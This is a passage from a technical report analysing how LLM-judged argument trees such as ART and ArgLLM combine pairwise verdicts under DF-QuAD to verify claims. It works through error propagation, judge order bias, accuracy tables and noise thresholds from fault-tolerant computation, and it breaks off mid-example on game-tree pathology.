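Wadhwa and colleagues' system compares supporting arguments only with attacking ones. Each step of a cycle therefore switches sides, and returning to the start takes an even number of steps, so three-way cycles are impossible. A two-way cycle is also impossible, because both arguments would have to win the same comparison, so the shortest possible cycle has four arguments.

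Suppose the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon has two supporters and two attackers. Supporter *a*1 is the wall's length and *a*2 is that many books call it visible. Attacker *b*1 is the wall's width and *b*2 is Alan Bean's report from the Moon. A judge might decide as follows:

- *a*1 beats *b*1, because thousands of kilometres sounds more impressive than a few metres.
- *b*1 beats *a*2, because a measurement is better than hearsay.
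- *a*2 beats *b*2, because many sources are better than one.
- *b*2 beats *a*1, because an eyewitness is better than an inference.

Each verdict has a reason, but no ranking fits all four verdicts. Every argument has one win and one loss. The Bradley–Terry strengths start at 0.25, which makes the expected number of wins one for each argument. That matches the verdicts, so the strengths stay at 0.25. Repeated contests between four equally good arguments, with each side winning half the time, would give the same strengths.

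A system that looks only for three-way cycles would find nothing wrong here, because *a*1 and *a*2 never meet. If they had met, a win for *a*1 would have created a three-way cycle with *b*2, and a win for *a*2 would have created one with *b*1. Checking for three-way cycles is enough when every item meets every other, because any longer cycle then contains a three-way one. Liu and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a four-item cycle in a set of incomplete comparisons.

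With one verdict per contest and no ties, the four contests have 16 possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, one in each direction. In each of the other 14, at least one argument is unbeaten, and the strength of every argument that lost a contest goes to 0 given enough steps. So at this breadth the model returns either four equal strengths or extreme ones, never a graded ranking.

The absence of a cycle is also weak evidence that the judge is good. Suppose both attackers are really better than both supporters, and the judge errs independently on 30% of contests. A cycle requires two correct verdicts and two errors in one of two arrangements, so its probability is 2 × 0.3² × 0.7², or about 9%. Even a judge that chose winners at random would produce a cycle only 12.5% of the time.

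Wadhwa and colleagues' algorithm does not check for cycles, but a check could be added without extra calls to the judge. If the judge has picked a winner between every supporter and every attacker, any cycle of more than four arguments includes four that form a cycle themselves, so it is enough to check every group of two supporters and two attackers. With three supporters and three attackers, there are nine such groups.

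## How does a wrong verdict change the conclusion at the top of the tree?

In the smallest tree, with one supporter and one attacker, a single wrong verdict can make a false claim come out as true. In larger trees, the effect depends on where the misjudged contest is in the tree and on the rule that combines the arguments. Wadhwa and colleagues published the formulas for their claim-checking system, ART, in enough detail to calculate the effect by hand.

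### How ART turns verdicts into an answer

ART works through a claim in six steps:

1. A language model writes supporters and attackers for the claim. If the tree has a second level, it does the same for each of those arguments. It can answer "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument.
2. A judge model gives each argument an intrinsic strength.
3. The judge compares every supporter of a statement with every attacker of the same statement, and picks one or declares a tie.
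4. A program turns the verdicts into Bradley–Terry strengths, which add up to 1 among the arguments directly below one statement.
5. The program blends the two scores. A setting called λ (lambda) controls the mix, and the main version uses λ = 0.5: blended strength = (1 − λ) × intrinsic strength + λ × Bradley–Terry strength.
6. Working up from the bottom, the program adjusts each statement's blended strength according to the arguments below it. If the root claim ends above 0.5, the answer is "true". Otherwise it is "false".

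The last step uses a rule called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Antonio Rago and others published in 2016. Other argument-based systems use it too, including the one in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026). The rule first pools the final strengths on each side:

support = 1 − (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

attack = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × …

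A single argument of strength 0.6 gives a pooled strength of 0.6, two such arguments give 0.84, and an empty side gives 0. Let *g* be support minus attack, and let *w* be the statement's own blended strength. Then

final strength = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *g* if *g* is positive or zero

final strength = *w* + *w* × *g* if *g* is negative

The statement's strength moves part of the way from *w* to 1 if the supporters are ahead, or to 0 if the attackers are ahead. An argument without replies keeps its blended strength.

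The root claim has no rival, so no contest result is blended into its strength. In the paper's example, the root starts at 0.5 and has a supporter and an attacker with blended strengths of 0.7 and 0.4. The answer is "true" in both cases, but the paper gives the root a final strength of 0.8, while its printed formulas give 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.65.

ART builds on ArgLLM, which Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. ArgLLM scores each argument on its own, without contests, and applies DF-QuAD to the scores, as ART does when λ is 0. In one of its examples, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a supporter scored 0.85 and an attacker scored 0.70. If the root claim starts at 0.5, those scores raise it to only 0.575.

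Users can see the scores and the rule, so they can correct them. In another example, ArgLLM wrongly rejected a claim because an attacking argument had a score of 0.9. If a user notices the fallacy in that argument and lowers its score to 0.5, the answer changes to "true".

### How an error moves up the tree

Suppose the final strength of one argument is wrong by a small amount *e*. The final strength of the statement above it is then wrong by

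± *e* × *r* × *c*

The sign is plus for a supporter and minus for an attacker. The factor *r* is 1 − *w* if the supporters are ahead and *w* if the attackers are ahead. The factor *c* is the product of (1 − strength) over the other arguments on the same side, or 1 if there are none, so the error has less effect when one of those arguments is strong.

Multiplying these factors at each level gives the effect on the root. Neither factor can exceed 1, so a small error in a score never grows on its way up. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) measures an argument's influence the same way, as the derivative of the root's final strength with respect to the argument's initial strength. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) presents this measure alongside a second one, the change in the root's final strength from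 removing the argument.

An error changes sign each time it passes through an attack. In the Great Wall tree, overrating the remark about desert roads raises the root's score, because the remark attacks the argument against the root. Overrating the reply about the wall's colour lowers the root's score, because that reply attacks the argument for the root.

Freedman and colleagues call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the root contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. They prove that under DF-QuAD, increasing a pro argument's intrinsic strength never lowers the root's strength, and increasing a con argument's intrinsic strength never raises it.

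A wrong verdict lowers one argument's strength and raises another's, and with λ at 0.5 each can change by half the scale.

### One contest decides the smallest tree

The worked cases below apply the paper's formulas to trees invented for this report. In each tree, the root starts at 0.5 and every other argument has an intrinsic strength of 0.6.

Language models can give arguments nearly equal scores in practice. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model scored the arguments in ten debates, and its scores averaged 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

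With one supporter and one attacker, the winner's Bradley–Terry strength is 1 and the loser's is 0. The blended strengths are 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 for the winner and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3 for the loser. The gap *g* is 0.5 if the supporter wins, which puts the root at 0.75, and −0.5 if the attacker wins, which puts the root at 0.25.

If the judge correctly picks the width argument over the length argument, the root ends at 0.25 and the system rejects the claim about the Great Wall. If the judge overrates the width argument's intrinsic strength by 0.1, the root falls by 0.025, because blending halves the error and the root halves it again. Picking the wrong winner moves the root by 0.5, 20 times as far.

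In this tree, the intrinsic strengths can't correct a wrong verdict. The verdict moves the gap by 0.5 in the winner's favour, and the intrinsic strengths contribute only half the difference between them. Even if the winner's intrinsic strength is 0.1 and the loser's is 0.9, the root ends up on the winner's side of 0.5, so ART gives the same answer as the judge.

Wadhwa and colleagues also ran ART with λ set to 1, which ignores the intrinsic strengths. They report that including the strengths improved accuracy by about 3% in relative terms. When Llama 3.1 8B judged its own arguments about TruthfulQA, a set of claims based on common misconceptions, accuracy was 52.8% without the strengths and 68.2% with them. These differences are puzzling, because if the root starts at 0.5, the same verdict leads to the same answer with or without the strengths.

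The two runs may have used different arguments or verdicts. The other possibility is that some contests ended in ties, since the intrinsic strengths can decide the answer when the judge doesn't pick a winner. Ties alone could produce a difference of 15.4 points only if at least 15% of the contests were tied.

### With a second level, three verdicts vote

A complete tree of depth two and breadth one has six arguments and three contests. The root's supporter meets the root's attacker in the direct contest. Each of them also has a supporter and an attacker of its own, which meet in a reply contest. A verdict favours the root claim if it does one of these things:

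- It picks the root's supporter over the root's attacker.
- It upholds the root's supporter, by picking the reply that backs it.
- It undermines the root's attacker, by picking the reply that attacks it.

The root's final strength depends only on how many of the three verdicts favour it:

| Verdicts that favour the root claim | Root's final strength | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.875 | True |
| 2 | 0.625 | True |
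| 1 | 0.375 | False |
| 0 | 0.125 | False |

Suppose the root's supporter wins the direct contest but both reply contests go against the claim. The supporter has a blended strength of 0.8, and the reply attacking it wins by 0.8 to 0.3, so its final strength is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The root's attacker has a blended strength of 0.3, and the reply supporting it wins by the same margin, so its final strength is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The supporter ends 0.25 weaker than the attacker, which leaves the root at 0.375.

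The replies count this much because, under DF-QuAD, reversing a reply contest changes *g* from 0.5 to −0.5 for the argument above it, which lowers that argument's strength by exactly 0.5, whatever its blended strength. Reversing the direct contest changes two blended strengths by 0.5 each, but the replies halve both changes. Either way, the root moves by 0.25. These results hold for any shared intrinsic strength, not just 0.6.

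With equal intrinsic strengths, two reply verdicts override the direct contest at any λ above 0. At λ = 1, the direct contest has no effect, because winning a reply contest sets an argument's strength to 1 and losing one sets it to 0, regardless of where it started.

Suppose the judge in the Great Wall tree correctly prefers the width argument to the length argument. It then upholds the length argument because the wall is thousands of kilometres long. In the last contest, it prefers the remark about desert roads to the width argument. Two of the three verdicts now favour the claim, so the root ends at 0.625 and the system concludes that the wall is visible from the Moon. A tree with only the direct contest would have given the right answer.

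### Two arguments on each side

In a tree of depth one and breadth two, the judge compares each supporter, *a*1 and *a*2, with each attacker, *b*1 and *b*2. If the supporters win all four comparisons, they share the Bradley–Terry strength equally, at 0.5 each. Each supporter then has a blended strength of 0.55, and each attacker has 0.3. The pooled support is 1 − 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.7975, the pooled attack is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and the root ends at about 0.644.

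Now suppose *a*2 loses to *b*2. Losing a contest should hurt the claim, but the root rises to about 0.675. Only *a*1 is unbeaten now, so the fitting procedure gives it a strength of 1 and everyone else 0. The supporters' blended strengths become 0.8 and 0.3, which pool to 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. DF-QuAD favours one strong argument and one weak one over two medium ones with the same total, and *b*2 gets nothing for its win. (The fitting approaches these values slowly. After 100 steps, the paper's limit, the root would be at about 0.67.)

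The answer is "true" in both cases, but a lower starting strength for the root can make the two answers differ. From a starting strength of 0.25, the root ends at 0.466 with four wins and 0.513 with three, so a user who corrected the one verdict against the claim would change the answer from "true" to "false". Freedman and colleagues' guarantee covers changes to intrinsic strengths, but not changes to verdicts that pass through a Bradley–Terry model.

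With the root at 0.5, the claim comes out true if at least one supporter beats both attackers, which happens in 7 of the 16 possible sets of verdicts. In another 7, at least one attacker beats both supporters, and the claim comes out false. The remaining two sets are the four-argument cycles from the previous section. They leave the root at exactly 0.5, which ART counts as "false".

On a balanced set of claims, this rule would be as accurate as a majority of three verdicts if the four verdicts were independent and equally accurate. Single contests judged by Llama 3.3 70B gave the right answer about 69% of the time in the ART study, so breadth two would have reached 77% under those conditions. It also reached about 69%, averaged over five models and three sets of claims. The added breadth raised accuracy in nine of the 15 combinations of model and claim set and lowered it in the other six,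 although Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that breadth helps. The extra verdicts probably repeated the errors of the first one, or the extra arguments were worse.

Averaging the roots of two separate small trees did not improve accuracy. Across 27 combinations of writer, judge and dataset, accuracy averaged 63.9% with two trees and 64.8% with one.

### The prompt doesn't separate order from side

ART's comparison prompt always lists the supporting argument first, and the program runs it only once for each pair. The published results therefore can't show whether a judge favours supporting arguments or whichever argument comes first. The prompt also lists "attack stronger" first among the possible answers and uses it as the only sample answer, which may bias the judge towards the attacking argument.

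The slot is tied to the conclusion, so a judge that always picked the supporter would put the root at 0.75 at depth one. At depth two, its verdict in the direct contest and its decision to uphold the root's supporter would both favour the claim, but its decision to uphold the root's attacker would count against it, so the root would end at 0.625. The judge would therefore answer "true" to every claim at both depths, and score 50% on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims.

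Llama 3.3 70B, the judge in ART's main results, changed a quarter of its verdicts on JudgeBench when the answers swapped places. Judging each of ART's pairs in both orders would show how many of its verdicts depend on the order. It wouldn't show whether the judge favors supporting arguments, because each argument keeps its role as supporter or attacker in both orders. Measuring that would require pairs in which the same argument appears once as a supporter and once as an attacker, for example under a claim and its negation.

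### How accurate the trees were

Wadhwa and colleagues tested ART on three sets of about 500 claims each, half of them true. They adapted the claims from medical exam questions, from general-knowledge questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA), and from TruthfulQA. The next table gives average accuracy over the three sets for trees of depth one and breadth one.

| Method | Four smaller models | Llama 3.3 70B |
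|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 59.2% | 79.5% |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 62.4% | 80.1% |
| ArgLLM, same model writes and judges | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| ART, same model writes and judges | 59.4% | 74.7% |
| ArgLLM, Llama 3.3 70B judges | 63.9% | – |
| ART, Llama 3.3 70B judges | 67.6% | – |

When the smaller models judged their own arguments, ART was no more accurate than simply asking them whether the claim was true. Using the 70B judge raised ART's accuracy by 8.2 points, but it also raised ArgLLM's by 6.6, and ArgLLM has no contests. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on holding contests.

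The 70B model was also more accurate when it answered directly than in any of these trees. The paper's favourable comparisons are between a tree with a 70B judge and a small model answering alone. A developer with access to the 70B model would therefore use a tree only to get reasons that a person can inspect and correct.

### Why did a second level make ART worse?

With three independent verdicts at 70% accuracy each, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, so a second level should help. In the experiments it did serious damage to ART and almost none to ArgLLM. All of these trees have breadth one and Llama 3.3 70B as judge:

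| | ArgLLM, depth 1 | ArgLLM, depth 2 | ART, depth 1 | ART, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B's arguments, StrategyQA | 68.4% | 68.2% | 75.8% | 58.2% |
| Average of five models on three sets | 64.7% | 65.7% | 69.0% | 56.3% |

ART lost accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The paper says that breadth matters more than depth, but doesn't explain the loss. ArgLLM handled a second level of arguments, so the loss probably comes from the contests or how ART uses them.

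One possible explanation for the loss of accuracy is that the reply contests have two of the three votes but contain little information about the claim. If their verdicts were coin tosses, the tree would be right when the direct contest was right and at least one toss agreed with it, or when the direct contest was wrong and both tosses opposed it. Accuracy would then be halfway between the depth-one figure and 50%. For the 70B model on StrategyQA, that would be 62.9%, but the actual figure was 58.2%. Over all 15 combinations, the predicted average is 59.5% and the actual average was 56.3%, with accuracy clearly lower than predicted in 12 of them. Uninformative reply verdicts could therefore explain most of the loss, but probably not all of it.

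An easy test is to apply a different update rule to the saved verdicts. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that existing rules often give divergent or counterintuitive results even on simple trees. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) compares how strongly one argument affects another under different rules. Under drastic rules such as DF-QuAD, an unopposed attacker with a strength near 1 reduces its target's strength almost to 0, while under milder rules such as quadratic energy, the target keeps half its strength.

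Quadratic energy replaces the gap *g* with *E*² ÷ (1 + *E*²), where *E* is the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers'. A reply contest that ends 0.8 to 0.3 then moves its parent by a fifth of the available distance instead of half. In the three-contest tree, a supporter that wins the direct contest and loses its reply contest falls only to 0.64, while the attacker rises to 0.44, so the direct contest always decides the answer. If ART's accuracy on StrategyQA returned to about 75% under this rule, the weight given to replies would be the cause of the drop. Freedman and colleagues found that the two rules gave almost the same accuracy in ArgLLM, but ArgLLM has no contests, so its strengths are much closer together.

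The judge may also be answering a different question at the lower level. The prompt asks which argument is stronger with regard to the truth of the statement above it, and at the lower level that statement is itself an argument. A judge can be right that the wall is thousands of kilometres long and still move the root claim toward the wrong answer, because the length is true but hardly relevant. If the judge upheld the arguments on both sides, the two reply verdicts would cancel out. They skew the conclusion when the wrong side's argument is a plain fact and the right side's argument is easier to dispute. To test this, people could label each reply contest in a sample twice, once for whether the verdict was right about the statement and once for whether it favoured the right answer to the root claim.

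Ties could also explain the fall from 75.8% to 58.2%. The judge's instructions are to declare a tie if the arguments are "orthogonal or insufficiently supported", which may describe many short replies. A tie causes a division by zero, and if the program then labels the claim false, it will be right about half the time. For this to explain the whole fall, about 44% of the reply contests would have to be ties, assuming that direct contests rarely were. Counting the ties, and the share of claims that ART called false, would show whether ties are the cause.

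Missing arguments could do similar damage. The writer can answer "N/A", and may do so more often when asked to attack a plain fact. The algorithm holds no contest when one side is empty, so a lone reply keeps its full intrinsic strength and acts on its parent unopposed. If the program instead keeps "N/A" as the text of an argument, the judge will compare a real argument with a placeholder. Rerunning the analysis only on trees with no missing arguments would show whether they affect the results.

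A preference for the first slot is a less likely cause. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the supporter deserves to win and 50% of the time when the attacker does. Its average accuracy at depth one is 70%. At depth two, if errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts is right on 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones, an average of 80%. The bias partly cancels out because it also makes the judge more likely to uphold the root's attacker, which counts against the claim.

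Finally, the code or the table may contain a mistake. Running the depth-two trees with λ at 0 should reproduce ArgLLM's 68.2% on StrategyQA, and raising λ in small steps would show at what value accuracy drops. Accidentally using the wrong judge can't explain that row, because the same 70B model wrote and judged the arguments.

### How much comes from the root's starting score

A tree doesn't have to start its root at 0.5. Freedman and colleagues also tried asking the model how confident it was in the claim and using the answer as the root's starting score. These are the averages for seven models, including GPT-4o mini, on three sets of claims:

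| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the claim, no arguments | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM from that confidence, depth 1 | 66.0% |
| ArgLLM from that confidence, depth 2 | 65.4% |
| ArgLLM from 0.5, depth 1 | 60.4% |
| ArgLLM from 0.5, depth 2 | 61.6% |

The trees were about as accurate as the model's initial opinion, and did worse without it. In ArgLLM, a good starting score also limits the damage from a badly scored argument, because the two sides usually have similar strengths and move the root's score only a little. ART's contests override the starting score. When intrinsic strengths are equal, losing the only contest halves the root's score, so even a claim that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.45.

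A good starting score can hide worthless argument scores. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl et al., 2025) compares four ways of scoring the arguments in ArgLLM. One is to ask the model for a number. The other three measure how much ten model-generated versions of an argument agree in meaning. The experiments cover three fairly small models, three sets of claims, two tree depths and two kinds of starting score, which makes 36 configurations.

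Asking the model for a number was the most accurate method in 25 configurations and was never significantly worse than the best. With the root at 0.5, it averaged 64.4% accuracy. Eccentricity, which relies on agreement between versions of an argument, averaged 50.8%, about the same as guessing, presumably because a model can write much the same bad argument ten times. But when the root started from the model's own confidence, trees with Eccentricity scores also reached 64.4%, even though those scores contributed almost nothing. Testing whether the arguments help therefore requires either a neutral root or a comparison with the starting score alone.

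Depth again made little difference to ArgLLM's accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues asked for a number, average accuracy went from 64.2% to 64.6% with a neutral root, and from 68.5% to 68.2% with an estimated one. They ran each configuration only once, so differences this small can't be distinguished from chance variation.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested a stronger model on real debates. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the debates' outcomes, such as which side won over more of the audience or whether a Wikipedia article was deleted. The model was right 74.4% of the time when it answered directly, while ArgLLM with a neutral root was right 65.7% of the time at depth one and 64.6% at depth two. These questions are about what people decided, not whether a claim is true, so an argument's persuasiveness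 is a better guide here than in claim checking.

The researchers then built their own system, Qnt-Arg, which writes arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the debate. It scores an argument's validity and its relevance to the statement above it separately, then multiplies the two, so a true but irrelevant argument can get a low combined score. The root's starting value comes from a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of text.

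At depth two, Qnt-Arg was right 78.4% of the time, and merging the two scores lowered that to 76.7%. The decision model alone was right 77.0% of the time, so the tree added 1.4 percentage points to the starting accuracy. With a neutral root, accuracy was 74.7%, about the same as asking DeepSeek directly.

In a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the decision model gave a probability of 0.385 that the side in favour had won. The tree raised this to 0.526, correctly making that side the winner. Without two replies at the second level, the root would have ended at 0.492 and the answer would have been wrong. Replies can therefore decide a close case even when they move the root by only 0.034.

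The tree helped most when the decision model was unsure. On questions where that model was at least 80% confident, the arguments changed 25 answers from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong.

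## Can a deep tree of unreliable verdicts still be trusted?

ART lost accuracy when its trees gained a second level, although a majority of three independent verdicts should be more accurate than a single one. In theory, depth can remove errors or multiply them, depending on how the tree combines its verdicts and whether their errors are independent.

### Chains of verdicts

Suppose a conclusion holds only if every verdict below it is right, as in a proof where each step relies on the one before. If each of *k* verdicts is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

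probability that all *k* are right = (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.1, this is 90% for one verdict, 59% for five and 35% for ten. With *p* = 0.3, it is 17% for five and 3% for ten.

The final answer can still be right after a mistake. If each error reverses a yes-or-no answer, two errors cancel out, and the final answer after *k* verdicts is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2*p*)ᵏ)/2. With a 10% chance of error per verdict (*p* = 0.1), that is 66% after five verdicts and 55% after ten, so a long chain is still close to a coin toss.

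*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies the first formula to systems that pass medical text through several judges in a row. If three judges each err 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 39%. Correlation between the judges' errors lowers this figure, although the review states that it raises it. If the three judges always erred on the same texts, the chance would be only 15%, and the review's own formula gives 19% at a correlation of 0.6.

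### Majorities of three

Voting can make errors less likely. Suppose three verdicts answer the same yes-or-no question, each is independently wrong with probability *x*, and a program takes the majority. The majority is wrong if two or three of the verdicts are wrong, which happens with probability 3*x*²(1 − *x*) + *x*³ = 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

A majority vote over three independent verdicts reduces an error rate of 30% to 21.6%. If the results of three such votes then go to another majority vote, and so on, the error rate falls to 12.0% after two levels, 4.0% after three and 0.5% after four. Four levels take 81 verdicts. Nesting has no advantage if a program can count all the verdicts at once. With nine verdicts, a single vote is wrong 9.9% of the time, compared with 12.0% for two levels.

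Nesting becomes useful when the counting is unreliable too. Suppose a judge model reads three lower verdicts, reports the majority, and gets it backwards with probability *ε*. Its report is wrong if it faithfully passes on a wrong majority or reverses a right one. Adding the two probabilities gives

new *x* = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³)

A fixed point is an error rate that this step leaves unchanged. One is always *x* = 0.5, because a majority of coin tosses is a coin toss. To find any others, let *d* = 1 − 2*x*, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for coin tosses. The formula becomes

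new *d* = (1 − 2*ε*)(3*d* − *d*³)/2

Setting the new *d* equal to the old one and dividing by *d* leaves *d*² = (1 − 6*ε*)/(1 − 2*ε*). This has a solution other than zero only if *ε* is below 1/6. The other two fixed points are then

*x* = ½ ± ½√((1 − 6*ε*)/(1 − 2*ε*))

Error rates that start below 50% settle at the lower value, and those that start above 50% settle at the upper value. If *ε* is 1/6 or more, every extra level brings the answer closer to a coin toss. The next table starts from verdicts that are wrong 30% of the time.

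| Error of each counting step (*ε*) | After 1 level | After 5 levels | After 10 levels | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.4% | 7.2% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 27.3% | 18.3% | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 30.1% | 30.5% | 30.7% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 33.0% | 40.0% | 44.3% | 50% |

A judge with an error rate just below the threshold therefore keeps a deep tree from collapsing but doesn't make it accurate. At *ε* = 15%, the answer after ten levels of voting is slightly less accurate than a single original verdict.

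### Computing with faulty parts

In 1952, John von Neumann asked how a system made of unreliable parts, such as a brain, could carry out long computations. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) describes his solution, which alternates steps that compute with steps that correct errors, for example by taking a majority over several copies. This keeps errors below a fixed level however long the computation is. Von Neumann showed that it works with parts that each output the majority of their three inputs, if each part fails independently less than 0.73% of the time.

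Later researchers found exact limits on the failure rate that simpler structures, called formulas, can tolerate. A formula is a tree of gates. Each gate takes a few yes-or-no inputs and returns one yes-or-no output, which goes to only one other gate. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, showed that the limit for gates with three inputs is 1/6, the same threshold as above. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates*, extended this result to every odd number of inputs. The limit is 23.3% for five inputs, and it takes 11 inputs to tolerate a failure rate of 30%.

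Two inputs can't form a majority, and the limit is lower. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in a paper with the same title as Hajek and Weller's, studied formulas made of NAND gates, which return "no" only if both inputs are "yes". If the inputs are two independent copies of a signal that is "yes" with probability *X*, and the gate fails with probability *ε*, the output is "yes" with probability

(1 − *ε*) − (1 − 2*ε*)*X*²

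One such gate reverses the signal, and a second layer reverses it back. Repeating this pair of layers can clean up the signal, but only if the process has two separate stable values, one for "yes" and one for "no". Evans and Pippenger showed that this requires (1 − *ε*)(1 − 2*ε*) to exceed 3/4, which means *ε* must be below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. Below that rate, NAND formulas can reliably compute any yes-or-no function. Above it, they can reliably compute only functions that depend on at most one input.

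That impossibility result assumed that the formula's inputs were noisy too. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, removed this assumption and allowed every kind of two-input gate. His theorem has these conditions:

- The gates form a tree, have at most two inputs each, and handle only yes-or-no values.
- Each gate reverses its correct output with a probability of at least (3 − √7)/4, independently of the other gates. The rates may differ between gates.
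- The inputs at the bottom may be perfect.
- The formula counts as computing a function if its output is "no" more often when the right answer is "no" than when it is "yes", by at least some fixed margin.

Under these conditions, a formula can compute only functions that depend on a limited number of inputs, and the margin determines the limit. Unger conjectures that the same threshold holds for circuits, where one gate's output can go to several others.

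Evans and Pippenger's positive result is fragile because their construction relies on errors cancelling out, which requires all gates to fail at the same rate. Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, proved that for some failure rate below 8.9%, reliable computation is possible if every gate fails at exactly that rate, but impossible for almost all functions if an adversary can make some gates perfect. Judge models make far more mistakes on some pairs of arguments than on others, so an average error rate below the limit would not guarantee a reliable tree.

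### Do the limits apply to judge models?

Applying these theorems to judge models is an inference, and they fit only loosely. They concern functions with more and more inputs, so they don't rule out trusting a shallow tree. A single gate that fails 10% of the time is still right 90% of the time, and a tree with only three contests may work at much higher error rates.

The theorems also assume that the parts that combine the answers are faulty. In ART, a program combines the verdicts by exact arithmetic, so *ε* is 0 and the judge's errors belong in *x*. Even partly exact systems tolerate more noise. Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2020), in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, found a limit of 1/6 for formulas that mix faulty two-input AND gates with perfect XOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs differ.

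Argument trees also differ from circuits in that they can pass on graded strengths, such as 0.55 for a close call, while a gate must answer yes or no. Tan, Ho and Chuang show that one extra value can help. When two-input gates could also return a third value to signal an error, reliable computation was possible at failure rates up to 1/6. This suggests that letting a judge express doubt is useful, but the proof doesn't cover scores between 0 and 1.

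Finally, a gate has no information except its inputs, but a judge that reads the original arguments may notice that a lower verdict is absurd and ignore it. It may also repeat the mistake that produced the verdict, which breaks the assumption that errors are independent.

The 8.9% limit would best fit a system in which a judge reads only two lower verdicts and issues a new one. If half of all agreement is due to chance, the kappas on JudgeBench imply error rates of roughly 6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34% for Llama 3.3 70B. The first two would be under the limit and Llama would be far over it. But JudgeBench measures how well a model compares answers to hard questions, and combining two verdicts could be much easier.

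Majority voting also needs several answers to the same question, whereas replies in an argument tree often answer different ones.

### Shared and one-sided errors

The Condorcet jury theorem states that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) notes that correlated errors can eliminate this advantage, and describes copies of one fixed model as "a maximally correlated ensemble". That description is a little too strong for judges that sample their answers, since some of their errors differ from run to run.

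The next table shows three judges that are each wrong 30% of the time on a set with equal numbers of true and false claims. At each level, a program takes the majority of every group of three verdicts without error, so three levels use 27 verdicts from the judge.

| How the errors arise | One verdict | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate on every claim | 30% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
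| Always on the same 20% of claims, and independently at a rate of 12.5% on the rest | 30% | 23.4% | 20.4% | 20.0% | 20% |
| Never on true claims, and independently at a rate of 60% on false ones | 30% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 40.2% | 50% |

If all the verdicts reflect the same false belief, voting removes the random errors but not the shared one. Errors biased toward "true" do more damage, because verdicts on false claims are then wrong more often than right. Each vote makes the wrong answer more likely, until the tree's verdict is "true" for every claim.

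Partial overlap between judges' errors can make a majority vote less accurate than complete overlap would. Suppose that each pair among three judges errs together on a separate 5% of claims, and there are no other errors. Each judge is wrong on 10% of claims, but the majority is wrong on 15%. If the three judges had made all their mistakes together, the majority would have been wrong on 10%.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues estimate how much correlation costs a panel of three judges that each err 15% of the time. If the errors were independent, the majority would err 6.1% of the time. (The review prints 5.7%, which leaves out the case where all three are wrong.) With an error correlation of 0.6, the review's formula gives

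0.061 + 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.061) = 0.114

Using three judges instead of one therefore reduces the error rate by only about a quarter. The formula is exact if the three judges give one shared verdict 60% of the time and independent verdicts the rest of the time. Under that model, even an unlimited number of judges would err 9% of the time (0.6 × 0.15).

The weak point is the figure of 0.6, which the review presents as a plausible worst case for judges from one model family. It relies on the finding by Kim, Garg and colleagues that two models choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong. That finding leaves out how often the models are wrong on the same question, so it isn't a correlation between errors. The real correlation for a given set of judges could be higher or lower, so 0.114 is best read as an illustration.

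### Searching deeper and playing worse

Game-playing programs also use trees, and researchers have known since around 1980 that searching deeper can make them play worse. In a method called minimax, the program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards on the assumption that each player picks their best move. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), a 1985 paper that appeared online in 2013, describes a large class of games in which searching deeper makes the program less likely to choose a correct move, a problem called game-tree pathology.

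A small example shows how it can happen. Take a game with two moves at every turn that ends in a win or a loss. The player to move wins unless both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, so each position works like a perfect NAND gate with faulty inputs. Suppose the program misjudges each of the next positions 10% of the time, independently:

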